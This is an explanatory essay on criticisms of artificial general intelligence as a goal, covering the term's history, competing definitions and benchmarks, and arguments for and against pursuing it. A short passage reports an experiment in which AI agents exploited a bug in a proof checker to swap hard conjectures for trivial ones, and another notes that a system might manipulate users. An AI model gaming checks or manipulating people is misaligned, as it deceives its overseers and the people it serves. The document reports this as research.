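# Criticisms of Artificial General Intelligence as a Goal for AI Research, Safety and Governance

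## What AGI means and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested label for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, Google DeepMind publishes scales for measuring progress toward it, and much safety research and policy work assumes that it will arrive. Critics of AGI as a goal have reasons that partly conflict. Some think AGI is impossible. Others think that something like it is close or already here, and that "AGI" is a bad name for it. Still others think it is feasible but the wrong goal. Whether each objection holds depends partly on how AGI is defined, and definitions differ widely.

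### Basic terms

A model is the program at the core of a modern AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers that developers adjust, using enormous quantities of data, until the program gives useful output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this adjustment takes. Narrow AI is a system built and tested for one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or flagging abusive comments. A general-purpose AI model can competently do many distinct tasks. The term is a legal category in the European Union and does not imply human-level ability.

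An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs programs and revises its work. Theorists also use the word more loosely, for anything that takes actions and gets results back.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. External validity is the degree to which a benchmark result holds outside the test. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers, users or society intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Many writers expect it to follow AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

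### A new name for an old ambition

The ambition behind AGI is much older than the term. In 1955 John McCarthy initiated a summer project at Dartmouth College on simulating human intelligence, covering topics including reasoning, language and self-improving machines. Over the following decades, the field built mostly narrow systems. *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term's meanings from jasmi.news, describes a computer that played backgammon as amazing but still far from what the founders had dreamed of.

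The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He prepared a poster of it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud worried mainly about self-replicating factories. A state that had them could multiply its arsenal within days, so its rivals would feel pressure to arm first and perhaps to strike first. He thought AGI could create the same danger. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. They had to be able to run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, but did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud feared a war machine that no longer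 depended on human workers and soldiers, who get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars.

Gubrud used the phrase first, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put it into circulation. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", apparently independently of Gubrud, whose paper Goertzel learned of only some years later. Sources differ slightly on the dates. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates Legg's coinage to 2001. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, whereas IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007,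 the year that references usually give for the book.

Goertzel had considered "strong AI", a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, but saw two problems with it. He thought its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the people who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Philosophers also already used "strong AI", John Searle's label, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel had reservations about "artificial general intelligence" too. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

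The term helped bring researchers together. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, ran a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the annual AGI conferences began at the University of Memphis in 2008. In Muehlhauser's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel says he wanted to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects, and that at the workshop he found many researchers who shared his ambition but had kept quiet for fear of their reputations. He recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time but outside the group, calls the term "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.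 She says it split the field arbitrarily into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited aims, although some of those aims, such as game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

Within a few years the dissidents had companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind and was already publishing from there when he and Veness complained, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), that the quest for general intelligence lacked a reliable way to measure progress. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the company as going "all-in". OpenAI has since sounded less committed. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 dwell more on the present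 and on who holds power. But OpenAI's *Our principles* still refers to "other AGI efforts", and by September the company's president was saying that AGI had probably arrived.

### What the main definitions measure

Legg had by then tried to say exactly what a machine would have more of if it had more intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the informal definitions that psychologists and others had offered and reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

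$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action, or the odds of each action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of its expected total rewards across all environments in $E$, with each one multiplied by $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

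There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and the measure depends heavily on how they are weighted. Under this rule, each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so preferring simplicity is already part of how intelligence is measured.

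Deep Blue, for example, gets a very low score. Its expected reward is very high in chess but low almost everywhere else, and chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to write down. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that just keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation, because the crude learner can use simple regularities in a great many environments. They are not sure that a human would do especially well either, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

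Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a test, and Legg and Veness worked on approximations. The formula ranks agents, with a theoretical optimum that Hutter named AIXI at the top, but it sets no score at which an agent counts as AGI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. The choice of weights matters because an environment that is simple to describe need not be one that anybody cares about. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one that leaves its values unexamined.

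In its charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, had earlier proposed a similar employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether the humans are average workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value, and that a machine able to do a job may still create no economic value because law, ethics or custom prevents its use. OpenAI has also used other definitions. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work, and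 the company's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a profit figure.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. "General" means capable of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
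|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

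From level 2 upward, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so an assessor would judge English prose against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's level in the general column is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, though it can be far better on some. ChatGPT in 2023 wrote short essays at a competent level, but was weak enough in mathematics and factual accuracy to stay at "Emerging". Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and they place OpenAI's charter definition two rows higher, at "Virtuoso". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could be asked to do so many different things. Morris and colleagues class such models as "Emerging AGI", meaning that they are general but not yet good enough.

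They did not list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably short of 100 percent. The columns have also drawn criticism. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers five degrees of generality, and a later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), reports their complaint that the grid treats generality as either/or. Google DeepMind has itself moved on to a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents this taxonomy and argues that existing efforts miss some of these abilities and lack solid comparisons with people.

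*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most cited AI scientists, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. The paper takes ten broad domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each domain is worth 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent counts as AGI.

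| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

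Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged", a term that has become common for very uneven ability, with superhuman results on some tasks and failures on others that people find easy. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories from experience. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain total hides such gaps. In people, an extreme deficiency in one faculty usually impairs the whole, so the paper holds that general intelligence ought to mean adequacy in every domain. GPT-5 scores 57 percent with an ordinary average but zero with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Newer models would score higher than GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to do so, especially on memory when extra software supports it, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent. Todd also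 guessed that even 100 percent might not be enough, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, would not count any of these scores as a measure of intelligence. In his view, a system can do well on familiar tasks through memorisation, and intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knew. His benchmarks therefore consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy.

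### One system under several definitions

A system could score full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage, a weakness it would share with GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90 percent, so it would not be AGI by their definition. If it also kept written notes, reread them at the start of each job, and with their help outperformed people without supervision at three fifths of all paid work, measured by wages, it would be AGI under the OpenAI charter. The notes would not raise its score from Hendrycks and colleagues, who designed their tests to measure the underlying ability and discount such workarounds, but an employer would find the workaround as good as the ability.

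Whether this system counts as AGI on the Google DeepMind grid depends on whether AGI must be able to learn and retain new skills, which Morris and colleagues left open. If a system only needs to beat the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, this one is at least "Competent AGI", but it may not be if learning is also required. The Legg and Hutter formula would give it a lower score than it would get with a working memory, but doesn't classify systems as AGI or not.

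Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran the same kind of exercise on real systems, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He tested the claim that current AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels, psychological testing or the learning of new skills, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were in fact replacing labour. He did all the selecting and scoring himself, so the result is more an illustration than a finding, but it fairly shows how people can agree on what a model does and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

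Even when assessors agree on a definition of AGI, they must decide what counts as part of the system being tested. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when run with the organisers' standard software. It scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Which score an assessor uses depends on whether they count that software as part of the system.

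### Three kinds of definition

These definitions, and most others, fall into three kinds according to where an assessor has to look.

Some definitions are based on the effect AI has, or would have, on work and the economy. The definition in OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's employment test are examples. So is "transformative AI", a term the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy adopted for AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities.

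Some definitions are based on a system's internal workings, meaning how it works or what it is like inside. Searle's "strong AI" is the clearest case. Goertzel's early description of AGI is close to this kind because it included a reasonable degree of self-understanding. Morris and colleagues read Gubrud's definition as partly of this kind because it compares the systems with the brain, although Gubrud wrote in the next sentence that they need not be modelled on one. Morris and colleagues would exclude all such definitions because, they argue, science has no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine.

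Definitions by test behaviour are based on performance on a set of tasks. The Google DeepMind grid, the ten domains, Chollet's puzzles and the Legg and Hutter formula are all of this kind, although the formula's test has infinitely many questions. The ten domains are a borderline case, because Hendrycks and colleagues use behaviour as evidence of underlying abilities.

An argument against one kind of AGI claim may not apply to the others. For example, proof that language models understand nothing they write would refute a claim that they are AGI in Searle's sense, but not a claim that they meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

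## The case for general intelligence as a goal

Researchers defend AGI as a goal on four independent grounds. The first is that generality is worth studying in its own right and narrow research had neglected it. The second is that general methods have overtaken specialised ones. The third is that the gravest risks come from generality, so safety researchers have to plan for it. The fourth is that a goal can guide research even if nobody can say exactly what counts as reaching it. Someone could accept one of these arguments and agree that people should prepare for AGI in case somebody builds it, without concluding that anyone should try.

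### Generality as a scientific target

Goertzel took up AGI during the 1990s "AI winter", a low point in the field's cycle of booms and busts. He told Musser that he and others thought the field needed to dream big again. Most AI systems did one thing. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explain why building more such programs would not have produced a general one. Much of the work in narrow AI goes into collecting and labelling data for a particular task, and even a system trained on several tasks is limited to those its engineers thought of. A general system can attempt a task nobody planned for, given only a description. Their example is a request for "equiantonyms", a word they define on the spot as pairs of opposites with the same number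 of letters.

Legg gave generality a formal meaning, in a formula he developed with Hutter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that both men co-wrote, uses the formula to compare specialised programs with AIXI, its theoretical optimum. On a fixed set of benchmarks, a specialised program may well beat AIXI. As the set of tasks gets broader, AIXI must eventually win, provided that it has had the same training data. So the best system for a known list of tasks differs from the best system for whatever tasks may come up, and progress towards the first need not lead to the second.

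That result is about AIXI, which nobody can build because it is uncomputable. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raises a related doubt in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any other machine's computation, but Easwaran isn't convinced that Turing would have extended this universality to intelligence. A universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the one it imitates, and slowness may count against intelligence. Easwaran still thinks Legg and Hutter have made the best case for universal intelligence.

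The scientific argument seems sound, but it gives no particular reason to aim at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas, in Musser, distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A researcher could learn a lot about generality from systems well below human ability. The argument also does not favour the companies' current methods. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would learn and reason better.

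### General methods against specialised ones

Mathematics in 2026 provides the strongest evidence that solving a hard problem no longer always calls for a purpose-built tool. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had guessed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing was about the best arrangement. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that most experts agreed with him for eight decades. The model found arrangements whose advantage over the grid grows as a power of the number of points. OpenAI had trained it for general reasoning, without specialising it in mathematics or adding software to search through proof strategies.

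Larger results followed in September, when an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. The proof was certified in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Scientific American also reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

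In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has a continuous two-way match with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but no smooth one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof that at least one such space exists, which is enough to settle the conjecture.

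None of these results clearly came from a model that the public could use. Three came from internal OpenAI models. For the Riemann hypothesis, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) identifies the model only as Claude, which could mean a public version or an internal one. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in August, in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a bound on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey it.

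In Alpöge's own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, a human specialist also played a large part. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches and found the right setting to try them in, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Lean, too, is extremely narrow software. The proof alone doesn't show how much generality helped. Measuring that would require a controlled comparison in which a specialised mathematics system was given the same problem and the same computing budget.

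Researchers have directly compared general and specialized public models in other fields, with mixed results. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT scored 72.5 percent and Claude 62.1 percent on questions about real wound images they had not seen before, ahead of models built for medicine. Neither version of MedGemma, a medical model, beat Gemma 3, its non-medical counterpart. But in materials research, *FrontierMat* (2026) found that extra training in the field raised a fairly small open model's score from 36.7 to 55.4 percent, level with GPT-6 Astra's 53.7 percent given the margin of error.

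A specialist model beat much larger general-purpose models at relation extraction, the task of identifying how the things mentioned in a text are connected. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters averaged 0.828 across seven benchmarks after training on the task, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.662. The small model also saw two worked examples before each question and the large ones saw none, but the researchers checked the effect of this difference and attribute the small model's lead to its extra training.

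The specialist models that did well in materials research and relation extraction were language models that were first trained on general text and then adapted. Agüera y Arcas suggests in Musser that the general training is so useful because a model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict the next word of any text. The evidence therefore supports general methods, at least as a starting point, more than it supports AGI as a goal. A hospital or a materials laboratory may do best with a general model specialised for its work, and such a model need not match people at most cognitive tasks.

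The mathematical results also come from a field where a computer can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, expects the same methods to work for anything that people can definitely test. He thinks this includes making AI better at making AI, which he considers unfortunate. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

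### Generality as a source of danger

A system that can take on tasks its designers didn't foresee can also find harmful methods its testers didn't consider. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents then denounced the cheating on their own initiative, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The researchers had not planned for the cheating or the protest.

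Google DeepMind's safety researchers think they have to prepare for such systems before there is clear evidence of what the systems can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI at level 4 on the grid of Morris and colleagues, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They see no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at the human level, and they find it plausible that developers will build powerful systems by 2030 and that AI will speed up its own development by automating research. They also assume that ability will not jump suddenly when developers add computing power and research effort gradually. If that is right, researchers can try out safeguards on weaker systems first.

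The plan covers two of the four kinds of harm that Shah and colleagues distinguish, misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm with the system. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities, restrict who can use those abilities, monitor use and protect the models from theft. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Developers would first try to train a well-behaved model, using AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. In case that failed, they would also limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as a company would with an untrusted insider. The plan leaves out honest mistakes, such as an AI overloading a power line it did not know needed maintenance, because ordinary safety engineering should deal with most of them. It also leaves out structural harms, which arise between many people, organisations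 or AI systems with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues point out that these four kinds of harm apply to AI in general. In their plan, AGI sets the level of capability that the safeguards should be able to withstand. Researchers could drop the term "AGI" and keep almost all of the plan.

Genewein and colleagues ask what happens after AGI, which they define as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of AI programs by 3. Together, these multiply the effective computing power available for AI by roughly 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. Even if individual models never improved beyond the human level, developers could run millions of copies and organise them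 into something like companies or markets.

For this reason, Genewein and colleagues doubt that progress would halt exactly at AGI. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. But they consider that progress might stop at AGI because a model trained on human writing may be unable to form basic concepts that people don't already have. They think a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

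The paper cannot show that any of this would be safe, because it assumes that researchers will have solved alignment well enough, even for systems beyond AGI. Genewein and colleagues call this a working assumption and "by no means a given". Even if it holds, misuse remains a serious problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe by itself, and that an aligned one could let its users cause one. They think that alignment techniques which avoid this trade-off are possible in principle, but that many current ones plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

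All of this is a strong argument for preparing. People who live near a volcano plan for an eruption without wanting one. A defender who cites the danger of AGI as a reason to build it must also claim that somebody will build it anyway and that the world will be safer if a careful developer gets there first. That may be true, but the danger doesn't establish it, and a careful developer who joins a race also intensifies it. Shah and colleagues themselves worry that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety.

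The dangers may also not come from generality alone. A general system that only answered questions would lack some of the dangers of one that pursued goals over long periods. Genewein and colleagues warn that even such a system might learn to manipulate people into asking more predictable questions, and they expect economic pressure to push developers towards autonomy anyway. But how much autonomy to add is a separate decision from how much generality to aim for.

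### Heading for a place with no clear border

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the pursuit of AGI with driving towards the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Nobody can say exactly where the Bay Area begins, but a driver can still head for it.

Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that, since intelligence is a continuum on the Legg-Hutter measure, neither AGI nor superintelligence needs a precise threshold, as long as the two are clearly far apart. Sharp borders can also be an artefact of the test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of an exam made up entirely of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Small models get everything wrong, while models above a certain size suddenly get most of it right. If the exam includes easier problems and gives partial credit for correct digits, scores rise gradually with model size.

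This is a good answer to the objection that AGI must be meaningless because it has no border. But it assumes that everyone agrees on the destination, as drivers heading for the Bay Area do. Drivers leaving New York for San Francisco and for Los Angeles can share a road for much of the way, but they eventually have to part. Researchers with different definitions of AGI may be in a similar position. When language models could do very little, most improvements brought them closer to AGI on nearly any task-based definition. Now, gains from an aid such as written notes may count as progress under OpenAI's charter but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The Legg-Hutter measure doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Genewein and colleagues note, two systems with similar scores can have very different abilities.

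Irving's comparison works best for people who have already chosen a definition of AGI, or who are still far from reaching it. It is equally useful to people who only want to prepare for AGI, because they also need to know whether AI is getting closer to it. Whether AGI is worth pursuing is a separate question.

### The claim that AGI is already here

If the border is vague, AI may also have crossed it already. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were general in five ways. They could deal with any topic people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. The models also invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose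 electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but unlike its predecessors, it could run any kind of program.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a similar case in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson's University of California article about the comment, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of working, or superiority to humans. They sorted the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They concluded that the leading language models had reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

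Several philosophers replied under the Daily Nous report. Tim Maudlin objected that a table listing a good answer to every possible question would pass any typed test without being intelligent. He argued that when a person answers well, we infer intelligence partly because we know the answers came from a human brain, and that it would be a mistake to ignore how differently a language model came about. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted midway because the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans, although some of what humans do involves movement.

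Maudlin's objection is about what happens inside a system, so it has little force against a definition based on performance. Story's objection is harder to avoid. If only tasks that a person can do at a keyboard count, Chen and colleagues have a strong case. OpenAI's charter is about work, so passing exams would not be enough to meet its definition.

Even if AGI has arrived, that does not mean anyone should have pursued it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig separate what AGI is from what it should be, and want people to debate directly who benefits and who gets hurt. If anything, their claim that AGI is already here makes it a less useful goal. A company cannot aim for what it already has, so one that accepts their definition and still wants better models must be pursuing something else, such as reliability, autonomy or superhuman ability. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI"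 now mean superintelligence. Chen and colleagues think that greater autonomy would not make the models more intelligent but does make responsible design and shared governance urgent.

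## The case that AGI is a badly formed research goal

In a 2025 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings, Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google argue that AGI makes a poor "north-star goal", a single aim that guides a whole field. They suggest that AI researchers may not agree on what they are trying to reach. They also describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing goals well, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. They do not define AGI or call it impossible.

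### Six traps

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. One of the sixteen, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, also explained the traps to policymakers. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) traces how the meaning of AGI shifted during a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House. AGI first meant something that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. It then meant "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a description broad enough to include a pocket calculator. A listener could easily have thought that the two men were discussing one thing throughout. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to disagreement only when nobody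 notices it. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and that helps both ideas adapt to new circumstances.

Without a clear definition of AGI, it is also hard for an experiment to fail, which is how the goal ends up "supercharging bad science". The paper's example is a 2022 study by Fei and colleagues, who took a model's ability to connect objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination" without establishing that this was the same as human imagination. If researchers don't say beforehand what would count against their idea, they can present almost any result as a step towards AGI. They may also mistake an engineering success for a scientific one. Salvaggio notes that engineers have done their job when a bridge bears its load, but nobody takes this as evidence that the bridge understands gravity.

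"Presuming value-neutrality" means presenting a choice about what matters as purely technical. In 2019 the psychologists Warne and Burningham argued for a purely statistical definition of intelligence because definitions vary between cultures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this approach hides the disagreement without settling it. They make the same criticism of Legg and Hutter, whose formula for intelligence gives simple environments more weight.

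Research goals sometimes win out for reasons that have little to do with their merits, such as money, luck or the equipment available. The name for this trap, the "goal lottery", echoes the computer scientist Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". Hooker argued that neural networks made their comeback in the 2010s largely because chips suited to parallel processing had become widely available. Similarly, a top benchmark score brings prestige and funding even when it is a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles were partly an attempt to change this pattern, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that media attention has turned the puzzles into another leaderboard.

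But the lottery is an odd argument against AGI in particular. AGI was out of favour during the same decades as neural networks, and Goertzel's colleagues hid their interest in it to protect their reputations. A rule against letting fashion choose the field's goals would have protected those researchers.

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for a shortcut that will take more work to fix later. "Generality debt" is the equivalent for a team that promises a general system and so puts off deciding what the system is for. Salvaggio gives an example from climate policy, where some experts accept higher energy use today in the hope that AGI will work out how to deal with the climate later. The paper lists eight things that machine-learning researchers have meant by generality, including the number of tasks a model can do, the variety of data it accepts, and doing things that surprise people.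 A model can improve on one of these without improving on another. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have raised a related worry that nobody can properly test a system meant for every environment.

Finally, "normalized exclusion" leaves out people whose lives the technology would change and disciplines with relevant knowledge. Most accounts of AGI involve machines doing people's work, yet Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say in it. Even the best universities have a fraction of the large companies' computing power, which leaves the companies to set the agenda. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly even defined AGI by profit in a private contract.

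### How much of this is about AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that their points apply to AI research in general. Some of the traps they describe would remain even if everybody stopped using the term "AGI" tomorrow. Researchers would still chase benchmark scores, build whatever the available chips made easy, and present exploratory findings as the results of tests they had planned all along. Exclusion would continue too. The paper's most striking example of it is a narrow AI system that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, a fault that persisted for more than eight years after it came to light.

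The developer of any general-purpose model can incur generality debt by using the promise of generality to put off a decision, even without promising human-level ability. Of the problems raised here, it is still the one most plausibly specific to AGI, because only someone who promises a general system can incur it. Unexamined values come with every measure of intelligence, including IQ tests for people.

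The illusion of consensus also affects other terms, such as fairness, but it probably does more harm with AGI. Companies announce or forecast the arrival of AGI, which nobody does with fairness, and investors and governments act on those claims. A hidden disagreement about what the term means can therefore be expensive.

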